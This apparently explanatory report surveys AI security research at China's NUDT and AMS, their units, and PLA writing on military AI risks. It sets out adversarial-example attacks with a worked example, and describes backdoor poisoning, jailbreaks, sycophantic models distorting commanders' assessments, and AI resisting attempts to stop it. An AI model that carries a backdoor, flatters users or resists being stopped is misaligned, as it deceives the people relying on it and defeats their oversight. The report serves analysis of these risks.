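# AI Security Research at China's National University of Defense Technology and Academy of Military Sciences

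## What is AI security research, and why does an army do it?

AI security research is the study of how attackers can make AI systems fail, and how the systems' owners can find the weaknesses first. Universities, companies and governments in many countries do it, as do armies. In China, the military's National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) in Changsha and Academy of Military Sciences (AMS) in Beijing openly publish papers on it.

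Both belong to the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed forces of the Chinese Communist Party. Foreign specialists disagree about how far the PLA is a fighting force. *The PLA Is Intended to Fight and Win Wars* (Tirk, 2026) describes a range of opinion, at one end of which is the view that the PLA's role as the last defender of Party rule hinders it in war. The PLA divides its modernisation into three overlapping stages, which *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) explains. Mechanization means matching the weapons of other major militaries in number and quality. Informatization means drawing data from those weapons and connecting them. Intelligentization means using AI to manage the resulting mass of data, automate weapons and speed up decisions. Mechanization has been a goal since the 1950s and informatization since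 the end of the twentieth century, according to Pekingnology's *Once-in-a-generation change in PLA guidelines*. Xi Jinping, who heads both the Party and the commission that commands the PLA, called for faster intelligentization in 2017, and in 2020 he named all three stages as the way to build a world-class military by mid-century.

Bresnick (2024), in *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, found the official definitions deliberately vague, and the PLA had at that time published no guidance on how it intended to fight an intelligentized war.

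### One word for safety and security

Chinese ordinarily uses one word, *anquan* (安全), for both safety and security, which makes the name of this research hard to translate. In *Not All Anquan Is the Same*, Zhao (2026) distinguishes the two by the direction of the harm. Safety concerns harm that a system may do to its surroundings, through a fault or inadequate design, while security concerns harm that a threat in the surroundings may do to the system. A car whose camera misses a pedestrian at dusk has a safety problem. If the camera misses the pedestrian because somebody planted a fake software update, the car has a security problem that causes a safety problem. Zhao, who works at Wuhan University, wants engineers to use *anbao* (安保) for security and keep *anquan* for safety, but he concedes that the old usage is well established in Chinese laws, standards and textbooks.

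So the English title of a Chinese document is partly a translator's choice. Zhao points out that three national vehicle standards have "information *anquan*" in their Chinese names and "cybersecurity" in their English ones. In December 2024, Chinese AI companies signed a pledge with the single word *anquan* in its title, and the English version used "AI safety and security", according to Alex Colville in China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025). The official English text of the *AI Safety Governance Framework (V1.0)*, by the Chinese standards committee TC260, has "safety" in the title and "security" in the first principle. In *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing*, Sheehan (2024) writes "safety/security" wherever the context doesn't show which is meant.

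*Anquan* also covers political risks. Colville describes standards that China's internet regulator issued in March 2025, which list 31 main *anquan* risks for AI developers to guard against. Violations of "core socialist values" are at the top of the list.

To tell whether a military paper is about security, it helps to check whether it involves an attacker. *Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition* (Peng, Peng and colleagues, 2022), written in English by a team at NUDT, raises "serious safety concerns" about models that identify vehicles in radar images. These concerns are about deliberate deception, which is security in Zhao's terms.

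### A small change that alters the answer

The usual tool of such deception is the *adversarial example*, an input that someone has altered on purpose so that a model gives a wrong output. Peng and colleagues write the general problem in one line. Let x be an image, y its true label, and F a classifier, a program that takes in an image and returns a label. The attacker looks for a change δ (delta) such that

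F(x + δ) ≠ y, with the size of δ at most ε.

The limit ε (epsilon) matters because without it the attacker could replace the picture of a tank with a picture of a cow, and a different label would be expected. When ε is small enough, a person would give the original and altered images the same label, but the model gives them different ones.

Researchers can measure the size of a change to an image by counting the pixels that changed (the l₀ norm), taking the straight-line distance between the original and altered images (l₂), or taking the largest change to any one pixel (l∞). A sticker on a road sign is small by the first measure but large by the last.

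The attack is simplest against a linear classifier, where it takes only arithmetic. The classifier multiplies each pixel's brightness by a fixed weight and adds up the results. It labels the image "tank" if the total is above zero and "truck" if it is below. In this example, the image has four pixels with brightness between 0 and 1, and the attacker may change each by at most 0.1.

| Pixel | Weight | Original | Change | Altered |
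|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | −1 | 0.4 | +0.1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.4 |
| 4 | −2 | 0.5 | +0.1 | 0.6 |

The original total is 1.2 − 0.4 + 0.5 − 1.0 = 0.3, which means a tank. The attacker darkens every pixel with a positive weight and brightens every pixel with a negative one, so all four changes lower the total. The new total is 1.0 − 0.5 + 0.4 − 1.2 = −0.3, which means a truck. Random changes would seldom have this effect, because only three of the 16 ways to move all four pixels up or down by 0.1 turn the tank into a truck.

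Real images have many more pixels, which helps the attacker. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed that the total shifts by ε × m × n, where n is the number of pixels and m the average size of a weight. In the table that is 0.1 × 1.5 × 4 = 0.6. Now take an image of 100 by 100 pixels with the same average weight, and move each pixel by a single step on the 256-level brightness scale of an ordinary image file. The total shifts by almost 59. (This flatters the attacker somewhat, because classifiers with more pixels tend to have smaller weights. The tendency is real all the same.)

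Goodfellow and colleagues tried the method on a linear model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. The model misclassified 1.6% of the ordinary digits and 99% of the altered ones. They set ε to 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, which visibly smudged the digits, but people could still read them easily.

A deep neural network has no single list of weights to work against, so the three researchers used the gradient, which gives for each pixel the direction of change that most increases the model's error. Their *fast gradient sign method* moves every pixel by ε in that direction at once. A change the size of the smallest bit in an 8-bit image was enough to alter the label that GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network of the time, gave to a photograph.

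They concluded that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like the linear model. Later measurements have weakened that explanation, though the attack itself has held up. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that an image and its altered copy do not lie in the same linear region of a deep network, and that there are more bends along the attack's direction than along a random one. The four-pixel sum, which is exact for a linear classifier, is therefore only a rough guide to deeper networks.

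### What the attacker can reach

The formula treats an image as a list of numbers that the attacker can edit. In a *digital attack*, the attacker edits those numbers directly, and the altered file goes straight into the model. In a *physical attack*, the attacker changes a real object or scene, and the change must still work after the victim's sensor has taken the picture. Researchers have put stickers on traffic signs, worn patterned glasses and used infrared light and laser beams. Peng and colleagues point out that the faint pixel changes used in digital attacks tend not to survive noise and filtering. A physical attack therefore usually needs coarser changes. Physical attacks matter more to an army because it normally can't edit an opponent's image files.

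Attackers also differ in how much they know about the system. The US standards agency NIST (2025) calls an attack *white-box* when the attacker has full knowledge of the system. The gradient method is white-box because it requires the model's internal numbers. In a *black-box* attack, the attacker can only send inputs and read the outputs, like a customer of an online service.

With a secret military model, even that may be impossible. The attacker then has to rely on *transfer*, which means that an adversarial example made for one model often fools another with a different design or different training data. The attacker can build a stand-in model, use full knowledge of it to make adversarial examples, and try them on the secret one. Transfer is only partial, though. When Goodfellow and colleagues made examples on one network and tried them on another, the second network got 40.9% of them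 wrong, compared with 89.4% for examples made directly for a network of that second kind.

The best-known defence is *adversarial training*, in which engineers make adversarial examples during training and teach the model the right labels for them. Goodfellow and colleagues gave ordinary and altered digits equal weight in training, and the error rate on altered digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size instead left the error rate at 86% to 90%. But the adversarially trained model still had an average confidence of 81.4% in its wrong answers. The team also tested it with the same fast method they had used in training, so the result is weak evidence of how it would perform against an attacker who spends more time. More than ten years later, defences in general are not much better. NIST describes most of them as empirical, meaning that engineers adopt them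 because they appear to work, without a proof, and a new kind of attack may defeat them.

All of this concerns a finished model. *Poisoning* takes place earlier, when an attacker inserts or alters training data or tampers with the model's parameters. One possible aim is a *backdoor*, hidden behaviour that starts only when a trigger the attacker has chosen appears in the input. The attacker typically has to act twice, first to plant the trigger and later to present it, and NIST lists outsourced training as one opportunity for such an attack. In a language model, the trigger may be a phrase. IAPS's *AI Integrity*, a think-tank publication, gives the example of a model that writes insecure code when the phrase appears.

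A *jailbreak* is a prompt that gets a language model to comply with a request its developers trained it to refuse, for instance by asking the model to play a part in a story. It requires no access to the model's training.

### Reliable, robust, trustworthy

The model that read 3s and 7s was right 98.4% of the time on ordinary digits. On that evidence it was *reliable*, meaning it consistently gave the right answer under the conditions its makers built it for. It was not *robust*, because its performance collapsed as soon as someone disturbed the inputs. Attackers can cause such disturbances, but so can fog, a new camera, or a desert background when all the training pictures had forest.

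This difference affects how to interpret published results. High accuracy on a standard set of test images is evidence that a model is reliable on similar images. Papers on attacks often report a *fooling rate*, which is the share of inputs on which an attack makes the model wrong. It is evidence about robustness, and strictly speaking only about robustness to that attack.

*Trustworthy* is the umbrella term. Bresnick surveyed Chinese journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022 and sorted the doubts they raised about trust into six categories: explainability, controllability, reliability, predictability, bias, and robustness and security. A system can do well on some of these and badly on others. For example, a classifier may resist every known attack but still give answers that nobody can explain to a commander.

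### Why an army needs this

From its first day in the field, a military AI system faces opponents with long experience of camouflage, decoys and jamming, while a civilian system may run for years without being attacked.

*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) reviews more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. The PLA asked for software to recognise targets in satellite photographs, radar images and video, identify submarines from sonar, and pick out people in camouflage. Many of the requests were for small, experimental projects, and a request does not show that anything entered service. Each of these systems would use a model to interpret sensor data before a decision is made, so an opponent who can fool the model would no longer have to hide from the sensor.

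American analysts have drawn this conclusion openly. Probasco and colleagues advise Washington to invest in deception and in countering Chinese sensors. PLA authors expect such tactics. In some of the articles that Wang and colleagues reviewed, they warn about backdoors and about fake signals, maps and videos designed to mislead the PLA's AI. China also has not fought a war for more than four decades, and some of the writers in Bresnick's survey complain that combat data for training are scarce. Models with too little training data cope badly with unfamiliar conditions and remain vulnerable to adversarial examples.

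Engineers who work out how an enemy could blind their detectors also learn something about hiding their own tanks from the enemy's detectors. Peng and colleagues subtitled their radar paper "Attack and Defense".

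## Which units of the two institutions do this work?

The radar paper came from NUDT, a university that admits school-leavers through the national entrance exam and trains them as officers and engineers. AMS is a research institute in Beijing whose staff, for most of its history, wrote about war and left building weapons to others. The two grew closer in 2017 and 2018, when the PLA reorganised its research. Six of their subordinate units appear on AI security papers, most under more than one English name.

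### The university in Changsha

NUDT began in 1953 as the Military Academy of Engineering in Harbin, in north-east China. More than 300 Soviet experts worked there before the Sino-Soviet split. By 1970 China's leaders feared war with the Soviet Union, and the academy's administration and four of its departments moved to Changsha in the south. Other departments became civilian universities or joined existing ones. The school took its present name in 1978.

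It is best known for its computers. Yinhe-1, from 1983, could do about 100 million calculations a second, a Chinese record at the time. Tianhe-1A became the fastest computer in the world in 2010, and Tianhe-2 held that position from 2013 to 2016.

NUDT answers directly to the Central Military Commission (CMC), the body through which Xi commands the PLA, whereas most Chinese military academies answer to a single service, such as the army or the navy. The PLA gives organisations grades, much as it gives officers ranks, and NUDT's grade is one step above that of the main service academies. NUDT has about 2,000 teaching staff, 8,900 undergraduates and 6,800 postgraduates. The large number of postgraduates helps to explain why a military university publishes so much, since doctoral students in engineering usually need papers to build a career.

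In 2017 the PLA cut the number of its academies from 67 to 37, and NUDT absorbed five academies. They taught international relations, defence information, communications, electronic engineering, and meteorology and oceanography. Some stayed in their old cities, so an author affiliated with NUDT may never have worked in Changsha.

### The academy in Beijing

The PLA founded AMS in March 1958. The academy's researchers wrote reports for the military leadership, drafted speeches for senior commanders, helped prepare China's defence white papers and studied foreign armies. AMS also coordinates research at other PLA institutions. In 2002 it had about 500 researchers, which made it the PLA's largest research institution. Like NUDT, it answers to the CMC.

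Under that arrangement, the people who studied future wars and the people who understood what computers could do mostly worked in different organisations. The 2017 reform was meant to bring them together. AMS took over technical institutes from other parts of the PLA, including those for military medicine and chemical defence, and got a new president, Yang Xuejun. Yang is a computer scientist who earned his master's degree and doctorate at NUDT, became chief designer of the Yinhe-3 supercomputer at 31, and later led the design of Tianhe-1. He had been president of NUDT since 2011 and moved directly to AMS in July 2017.

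When Xi visited the academy in 2018, he set out its new task of innovating in military theory, defence technology and the way the PLA organises research.

The most important new unit for AI was the Defense Innovation Institute, which AMS set up to work on emerging technology. It has one centre for AI and another for unmanned systems. Elsa Kania, an American specialist on Chinese military technology, described the institute in her June 2019 testimony to a US congressional commission, *Chinese Military Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*. Accounts published that year put the AI centre's research staff at a little over 100, and the two centres together at about 200.

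In July 2026 the PLA's newspaper described three of the institute's projects in *军事科学院国防科技创新研究院瞄准战场需求科研攻关*, an article on the military's news site, 中国军网. When a ship's equipment broke down during an exercise at sea and the manufacturer's spare part was too far away, a team from the institute scanned the part, modelled it and 3D-printed a copy. Another team wrote software robots, programs that carry out routine computer tasks, for a unit that was struggling to automate its work. Some of the unit's posts no longer need anyone on duty.

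The third project is closest to AI security. Researchers took their own AI system into an exercise run by one of the PLA's regional commands. They used it to process data from several types of equipment, which let them assess how well the equipment had detected and tracked things on what the article calls the electronic battlefield. The team then took the data back to the laboratory and used them to improve the system.

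The article is publicity. All three of its stories are successes, and it doesn't identify any units or equipment. Nobody in it tries to fool an AI system, but it does show that researchers from the institute have access to exercise data, which civilian academics working on the same problems would normally lack.

### Who is in charge

Lieutenant General Li Xiang has been president of NUDT since 2019. General Yang is still publicly listed as president of AMS, and General Ling Huanxin as its political commissar since June 2023. A political commissar represents the Party in a PLA organisation and shares authority with its commander or president.

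These listings may well be out of date because the Party has purged senior officers in the military academies as well as the fighting services. Lin, Hart and colleagues (2026), in *The Purges Within China’s Military Are Even Deeper Than You Think*, counted 36 generals and lieutenant generals officially purged since 2022. They counted another 65 as missing or possibly purged, based on their absence from meetings they should have attended.

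Full generals fared worst. The team found that 41 of the 47 officers who held that rank in 2022 or reached it later had been purged or possibly purged. Yang became a general in 2019 and Ling in 2023, so both are in this group. That isn't evidence against either man, and the heaviest losses were in the Rocket Force, where investigators were looking into corrupt procurement. But so many generals were affected that it would be rash to assume both men are still in their posts.

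The commission above them has also shrunk. By February 2026 only Xi and one general, Zhang Shengmin, remained on it. Lin and colleagues examined 52 key PLA posts and found that 11 had a regular holder, 23 had an acting one, and 12 seemed to be vacant. They had no information on the other six.

Daily business has continued regardless, according to the same analysis, although it is unclear whether acting leaders have the authority to change the PLA's direction. For a laboratory, this probably means existing projects continue and big new ones have to wait. The newspaper article about the Defense Innovation Institute appeared five months after the analysis, and the work it describes looks undisturbed. The only leader it quotes, surnamed He, directs an unnamed centre.

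### Six units and their many names

Outsiders know which units do this work because scientific papers list each author's employer under the title. The units' English names vary from paper to paper, so the Chinese name is the safest way to identify a unit.

| Institution | Unit | Chinese name | Other English names | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMS | Defense Innovation Institute | 国防科技创新研究院 | National Innovation Institute of Defense Technology | AI and unmanned systems, including camouflage against object detectors |
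| AMS | Institute of Systems Engineering | 系统工程研究院 | Institute of System Engineering | Large military systems and their security, including cyber defence |
| NUDT | College of Systems Engineering | 系统工程学院 | College of System Engineering; earlier, College of Information Systems and Management | Planning, simulation and evaluation of military systems |
| NUDT | College of Electronic Science and Technology | 电子科学学院 | College of Electronic Science; earlier, College of Electronic Science and Engineering | Radar and target recognition |
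| NUDT | College of Computer Science and Technology | 计算机学院 | College of Computer; School of Computer | Supercomputers, software and networks, and more recently language models |
| NUDT | College of Intelligence Science and Technology | 智能科学学院 | College of Intelligence Science; earlier, College of Mechatronics and Automation | Robots, drones and automatic control |

The last column is only a rough guide. Researchers at several of these units train image classifiers, for example, and any of them may publish on how to fool one.

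The AMS's Defense Innovation Institute is the hardest unit to track by affiliation. Its longer name, National Innovation Institute of Defense Technology, is so similar to National University of Defense Technology that a hurried reader can easily mistake an AMS paper for an NUDT one. Anyone counting papers by English affiliation may also count the institute twice, once under each name. Some of its authors list a second affiliation with the Intelligent Game and Decision Laboratory in Beijing. "Game" here refers to game theory, which studies situations where each player's best move depends on what the opponent does.

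Both institutions have a systems engineering unit. The AMS unit is a *yanjiuyuan* (研究院), or research institute, and the NUDT unit is a *xueyuan* (学院), or college. Because translators also render *xueyuan* as "academy" or "institute", the two units can have the same English name. Readers can then tell them apart by the parent institution or the city, since AMS is in Beijing and the NUDT college is in Changsha.

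NUDT also has two colleges with "electronic" in their names. The College of Electronic Science and Technology, which does the radar work, is in Changsha. The College of Electronic Engineering, which joined NUDT in the 2017 merger, is about 700 kilometres away in Hefei. Its subject is jamming and deceiving an enemy's electronics and protecting one's own, which is clearer from its Chinese name, 电子对抗学院 ("college of electronic countermeasures"), than from its English one.

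The name of the College of Intelligence Science poses the reverse of the translation problem with *anquan*, because English uses "intelligence" for both the ability to think and secret information about an enemy, while Chinese has a separate word for each. The college's name contains *zhineng* (智能), the word in "artificial intelligence", rather than *qingbao* (情报), the word for secret information. The college is a school of robotics and automation.

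AMS appears as the "Academy of Military Science", the "Academy of Military Sciences" and the "Chinese Academy of Military Science". The last name differs by little more than the word "Military" from that of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a civilian body with institutes all over the country.

### The changes of 2024 and 2025

Older accounts of Chinese military technology often mention the Strategic Support Force, which the PLA created at the end of 2015 to combine its space, cyber and electronic warfare units. In April 2024, Xi abolished it and replaced it with three smaller forces: the Aerospace Force, the Cyberspace Force and the Information Support Force, which maintains the networks and data systems that commanders depend on.

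AMS and NUDT never belonged to the Strategic Support Force, so they stayed under the CMC when that force was abolished. Their likely customers did change, since a method for protecting a military network would once have interested one large organisation and may now interest two or three. The force's own universities, one for space engineering and one for information engineering, passed to its successors. Older papers from these universities carry the Strategic Support Force's name.

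In mid-May 2025 China's defence ministry announced a new Information Support Force Engineering University in Wuhan, based on NUDT's College of Information and Communication. The college had grown out of two of the academies that NUDT absorbed in 2017, one for defence information and one for communications, so the transfer undid part of that merger. It reduced NUDT from 11 colleges to ten, but NUDT kept the four in the table.

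The transfer makes individual authors harder to track by affiliation. A communications engineer in Wuhan may have published under NUDT's name in 2024 and under the new university's name in 2026 while working in the same job. Journals can take a year or more to print a paper, so the old name will also keep appearing for a while.

### How people move between the two

Yang's career is the most visible link between the institutions. Another is that some authors who list AMS as their employer give e-mail addresses ending in nudt.edu.cn. They most likely studied or taught at NUDT, moved to Beijing when AMS needed engineers, and kept their old accounts, though some may be doctoral students enrolled at NUDT who do their research at AMS.

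An e-mail address is therefore weak evidence of where somebody works, and the printed affiliation is better. A paper that lists both institutions may come from two teams that worked together, or from one team whose leader works at one and used to work at the other. Counting every such paper as a collaboration would make the two institutions look more closely coordinated than they are.

Researchers can also work for the Defense Innovation Institute without joining it. 董, 贾 and 魏 (2026), three journalists for the PLA's newspaper, describe one such scheme in *军事科学院国防科技创新研究院探索构建“开源众创”科研机制*. The institute set it up with guidance and support from CMC departments. They say the institute collects technical problems from units in the field and publishes them as a list of tasks to the whole PLA. Experts, research teams and sergeants can all propose solutions. A panel reads the proposals without knowing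 who wrote them and scores them on originality, feasibility, military benefit and value for money. The chosen entrants build what they proposed, the unit that raised the problem tries out the results, and the entry with the best overall rating wins.

One army brigade, for example, had long struggled to clear obstacles from water. It took the problem to the institute, and a navy research team produced the winning solution. The equipment was being used in training 45 days later. The institute says the scheme has solved several hundred problems, in fields including "intelligent sensing", the field closest to target recognition. It keeps the resulting data and designs in a central database and uses money from higher headquarters to develop the best of them further.

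董 and colleagues mention military academies among the organisations the scheme connects, so a team at NUDT could take on a task from AMS and deliver the result to an army brigade. None of their examples involves attacking an AI system or defending against such an attack. The institute publishes the list of tasks only inside the PLA, so outsiders could not easily find out whether it has included such work.

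## Which AI risks do PLA authors discuss, and which do they leave out?

The Defense Innovation Institute does not share its list of tasks outside the PLA, but some officers and military engineers write about what could go wrong with military AI in journals and newspapers that foreigners can read. Two American think tanks have surveyed this writing. Bresnick, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, covered 2020 to 2022, and Wang and colleagues, at the RAND Corporation, covered January 2024 to July 2025.

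The surveys agree on many technical problems, such as poor data and models that an enemy can fool. They seem to contradict each other on escalation, the danger that AI turns a crisis into a war or a small war into a large one. Most of the authors Bresnick cites worried about it, while the RAND team found that PLA authors paid it little attention.

### Doubts about the machines, 2020–2022

Bresnick searched CNKI, a large Chinese database of journal articles, for titles and abstracts that combined AI with weapons or nuclear deterrence. He discarded irrelevant results, read the remaining 130 articles in full, and concentrated on the 59 that discussed obstacles to military AI. PLA affiliates wrote 20 of the 59, people in the defence industry 16, and academics at universities outside the PLA 12. Most of the other 11 gave no affiliation. Only about a third of the articles are certain to have PLA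 authors. NUDT was the most common affiliation, appearing 14 times, while the next most common appeared six times. AMS was not among the top seven.

Chinese authors who openly criticise the PLA may damage their careers, so Bresnick treated recommendations as evidence of weakness. A call for better standards, for example, counts as a sign that existing ones are poor. This is a sensible way to read cautious authors, though it will also include some recommendations that authors make out of habit.

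Several authors describe explainability as one of the main bottlenecks in AI. Neural networks give answers without reasons that a person could check, and these authors fear that commanders won't trust the recommendations. Others fear that people will rely on the system too much and stop checking it. Some single out nuclear command and early-warning systems, where acting on an unexplained answer could be disastrous. Writing about arms control for autonomous weapons in 2021, Niu Yifeng and Wang Chang pointed out that deep learning makes such weapons harder to predict as well as to explain.

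The evidence on controllability is thinner. Bresnick's summary table has two entries on it, that people may be unable to control AI systems fully and that military use therefore needs restrictions. He cites only two articles for these entries. He uses one on crimes involving AI weapons for both entries, and one on how the laws of war should regulate such weapons for the first only. Both articles make legal arguments rather than reporting engineers' observations of systems escaping control.

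Adversarial examples, the main subject of the laboratory papers, get even less space. Bresnick mentions them twice, both times citing the same 2020 article by Zeng Zilin about the American military's adoption of AI. NUDT engineers were publishing attacks on radar classifiers in the same period, but Bresnick's search could not have found the 2022 radar paper by Peng and colleagues, which is in English and is not about deterrence. Even so, the strategists he read seem to have understood the problem mostly in general terms, though a few worried that decoys and camouflage would fool China's sensors.

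PLA authors wrote more about cyberattacks. In *Foreign Affairs Review*, PLA-affiliated authors cited a 2011 attack on American drones at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada to argue that even the most advanced militaries are vulnerable. Others warned of data poisoning, in which an enemy contaminates training data. Some added that a military may never know whether an intruder has been in its network. Without knowing that, it can't be sure that the model it uses in war is the one it tested.

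PLA authors described several problems with military data besides the lack of recent combat experience. Two from the Dalian Naval Academy reported that some of the data existed only on paper. Others pointed out that exercises are less intense than real combat, so a system trained on exercise data may behave differently in a war. Even data from a real battle would be hard to label, because enemy decoys would leave the labeller unsure what the sensor saw. If the labeller marks an inflatable tank as a real one, a model trained on that data will learn to make the same mistake.

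Their remedies included simulated data, help from commercial companies, and methods that need fewer examples. One such method is *transfer learning*, in which engineers train a model on a similar problem with plentiful data and then adapt it to the military one.

The authors also complained about standards. One article described military systems as being developed in "scattered and chaotic conditions", and other authors wanted common rules for data, algorithms and networks. They thought testing was essential but that China's procedures were weak. Tests were expensive and lacked agreed standards, and nobody could test an autonomous weapon in every situation it might face.

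### Backdoors, hallucinations and flattery

By 2024, language models had become a common subject for PLA authors, who were also raising more concerns. Wang and colleagues reviewed more than 100 journal articles and news items. They started with some journals and followed leads to others, reaching a total of 16. They also went through the journal publications of faculty at NUDT's College of Intelligence Science, the robotics and automation school. They could read only an abstract or summary of many articles because the journals did not put the full text online. Engineers are more likely to mention a system's weaknesses in the body of a paper than in its abstract, so the review may understate how often PLA authors discuss them.

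Most of the articles were about how AI could speed up the kill chain, the steps from finding a target to destroying it. The authors generally treated risks as obstacles to that goal.

Backdoors are one risk that PLA authors discuss. Researchers at the PLA's Army Research Institute published a framework for assessing the vulnerability of different AI systems in a paper on evaluating backdoor defences. Other authors studied how to detect malicious code. Kang Ruizhi and Li Shengjie, of the Army Engineering University, worried that an enemy might attack the computing centres or power plants that keep the software running, rather than the software itself.

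Two of those who expected enemies to feed the PLA's AI false signals concluded that AI might "change the nature of the fog of war" without removing it. The survey found related concerns about *hallucination*, in which a language model presents something false as fact. In March 2025, Hu Jianxin urged readers of *PLA Daily*, the military's official newspaper, to guard against it. Some scholars were concerned more broadly about errors that no human would make. An officer reviewing a machine's work will probably look for the kinds of mistakes people make and may overlook unfamiliar ones.

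Researchers also continued to report shortages of real-world data on underwater sensing and complex air combat. They were still working on synthetic data and methods for small samples, much as the writers Bresnick studied had recommended.

Several PLA authors used the term *information cocoon* for what happens when a system keeps showing its user the same sort of information and the user stops considering alternatives. *PLA Daily* returned to the idea in June 2026, in an article about sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to tell people what they want to hear. *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield* (Liu, 2026) reported the article's argument that training methods and human feedback encourage models to go along with their users, even when the users are plainly wrong. If a commander has already settled on a plan, such a model may distort its assessment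 to support that plan and leave out the alternatives. The article warned that this would make miscalculation, losses and civilian harm more likely.

That failure involves no enemy, so it is a safety problem in Zhao's sense. It is a particular problem for the PLA because of what the PLA calls the "five incapables", things its officers often struggle to do. Wang and colleagues list them: judging a situation independently, understanding what superiors intend, making their own operational decisions, deploying forces and handling the unexpected. An officer who has trouble judging a situation alone is less likely to notice that a machine is flattering him. Some PLA authors propose more education in AI, while others want systems to present options in ways that make sound decisions easier.

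### What the RAND team hardly found

Wang and colleagues also checked PLA writing against the risks that Western authors routinely discuss. They found little about political instability, escalation, AI helping to spread weapons of mass destruction, or AI acting beyond human control.

The team judges the PLA papers by an American standard. For some of these topics it cites another RAND paper, by two of its own members, on the security problems of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at most intellectual work. PLA engineers trying to get a drone to recognise a truck had little reason to address that subject. The comparison shows which questions they weren't asking, but the same number of technical papers from American military laboratories might have shown similar gaps.

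PLA authors do write about loss of control, although the RAND team lists "uncontrolled AI agency" among the missing topics. They usually mean an unmanned weapon that malfunctions or acts against its operator's intentions, and the remedies they usually propose are better design, better manufacturing and a human who can intervene. The Western discussion also covers a capable system that pursues its own aims and resists attempts to stop it, a problem that a better-made weapon would not solve.

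Civilian officials in China have taken an interest in the risk that humans could lose control of AI. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported in September that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the same dangers that worried researchers at the American company Anthropic.

Wang and colleagues found no PLA article or report specifically about developing "politically reliable" AI, meaning AI that conforms to the Party's ideology. This is the most surprising gap, because China's internet regulator ranks political risks first and the PLA is the Party's own army. The RAND team suggests that the PLA assumes any AI system it acquires is already politically reliable.

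That assumption would be reasonable for a program that finds ships in radar images, but it is more doubtful for a language model that writes summaries for officers, since the model could repeat a forbidden view or produce one in response to a cleverly worded question. Other parts of the state have been more cautious. During the RAND survey period, government departments introduced several rules on AI-generated content, including penalties for output that defames the PLA. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the head of China's top intelligence agency, reportedly warned that AI could be an immediate risk to the Party's hold on power (The News International, *China’s spy chief reveals growing fears over AI’s impact on communist party*, 2026).

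### Do the surveys really disagree about escalation?

The search terms account for part of the difference. Bresnick used seven pairs of keywords, and six of them combined AI or machine learning with "deterrence", "nuclear weapons" or "strategic stability". Strategic stability usually means that no nuclear power sees an advantage in striking first, so a paper whose abstract mentions it beside "artificial intelligence" almost certainly discusses whether AI makes a first strike more likely. Bresnick's search was therefore bound to find people who think about escalation. The seventh pair, "weapon" and "artificial intelligence", was much broader, and he doesn't say how many articles each pair produced, so the size of the effect is unknown.

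(His appendix also gives the Chinese word for "deterrence" next to the English "nuclear weapons". This is probably a misprint. Even if he searched for the wrong word, the broader pair would have caught many of the same articles, because the Chinese for "nuclear weapon" contains the word for "weapon".)

The journals also differed. The RAND list consists mostly of technical journals, such as *Acta Armamentarii*, *Control Theory and Applications* and *Tactical Missile Technology*. It includes none of the seven journals that published the most articles in Bresnick's set of 59. *National Defense Technology* (国防科技) published nine of the 59, more than any other journal. The RAND team cited a couple of articles from that journal, although it is not on their list.

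Bresnick's footnotes on strategic stability cite *Foreign Affairs Review* and the *Journal of International Security Studies*. The RAND list includes no international relations journals, and articles on keeping drones in formation are unlikely to discuss nuclear crises.

This explanation is not enough, because the RAND team searched *PLA Daily* as well as technical journals. A third survey, *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (Takagi, 2025), examined all of the roughly 370 articles on military theory that the newspaper had published shortly before, in 2023. Takagi, a colonel in Japan's army, did not select articles by keyword, so keyword choice could not have tilted the sample towards escalation.

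Takagi found 132 articles on the military use of AI. Many of the articles he reviewed warned about its dangers, including unmanned weapons that get out of control or fire first without anyone intending it. Some warned that if machines fight faster than political leaders can decide, a crisis may escalate before the leaders understand it. He concluded that the PLA was deeply aware of the dangers.

| Survey | Period | Material | Finding on escalation |
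|---|---|---|---|
| Bresnick | 2020–2022 | 130 journal articles found by keyword, with 59 studied closely | Most of the authors cited expected AI to harm strategic stability |
| Takagi | 2023 | All theory articles in *PLA Daily*, about 370 | Many warnings about unintended first strikes and escalation |
| Wang and colleagues | January 2024 to July 2025 | More than 100 articles and news items, with 16 mostly technical journals | Little attention |

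PLA authors may well mention escalation fairly often but seldom study it. That would explain the difference between Takagi's findings and RAND's more simply than a loss of interest after 2023, though that is also possible. Takagi counted how many articles discussed each military use of AI, including 40 on decision-making and 27 on unmanned weapons. For escalation he says only "many", which could include a good number of articles that spend one paragraph on risks and the rest on how to win. The RAND team was looking for work that treated these subjects in depth.

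In the RAND survey, Wang and colleagues quote a September 2024 *PLA Daily* article by Pei Shuai, Shi Haiming and Huo Jianglei, which warns that autonomous weapons could lower the threshold for military action abroad. Wang and colleagues identify Shi as a professor at NUDT. They treat the warning as a concern about enemies adopting AI, but it is also an argument about how wars start. In January 2025, within the period the RAND survey covers, Center for China Analysis' *PLA Watch #1* (2025), a newsletter on Chinese military writing, listed PLA views on artificial general intelligence and deterrence among its main topics.

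The surveys also appear to differ on proliferation, but they cover different dangers. The writers Bresnick surveyed worried that terrorists would get AI-equipped weapons, while the RAND team looked for articles about weapons of mass destruction. Long Kun, the first author of one of the two articles Bresnick cites on the terrorist danger, had earlier been a master's student at NUDT.

### Why officers might stay silent

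Wang and colleagues say they can't tell why PLA researchers write so little about these subjects. They suggest that PLA researchers may not be interested, may underestimate the risks, or may write about them only in classified or internal journals. They also suggest that the PLA may think some of these problems belong to civilian safety researchers.

Ignorance is the least convincing explanation for the silence on escalation, because the authors Takagi surveyed described the danger quite precisely. Ignorance is harder to rule out as the reason for the silence on AI that pursues its own aims, since the warnings Takagi and Bresnick found are mostly about weapons that malfunction or that people cannot fully control.

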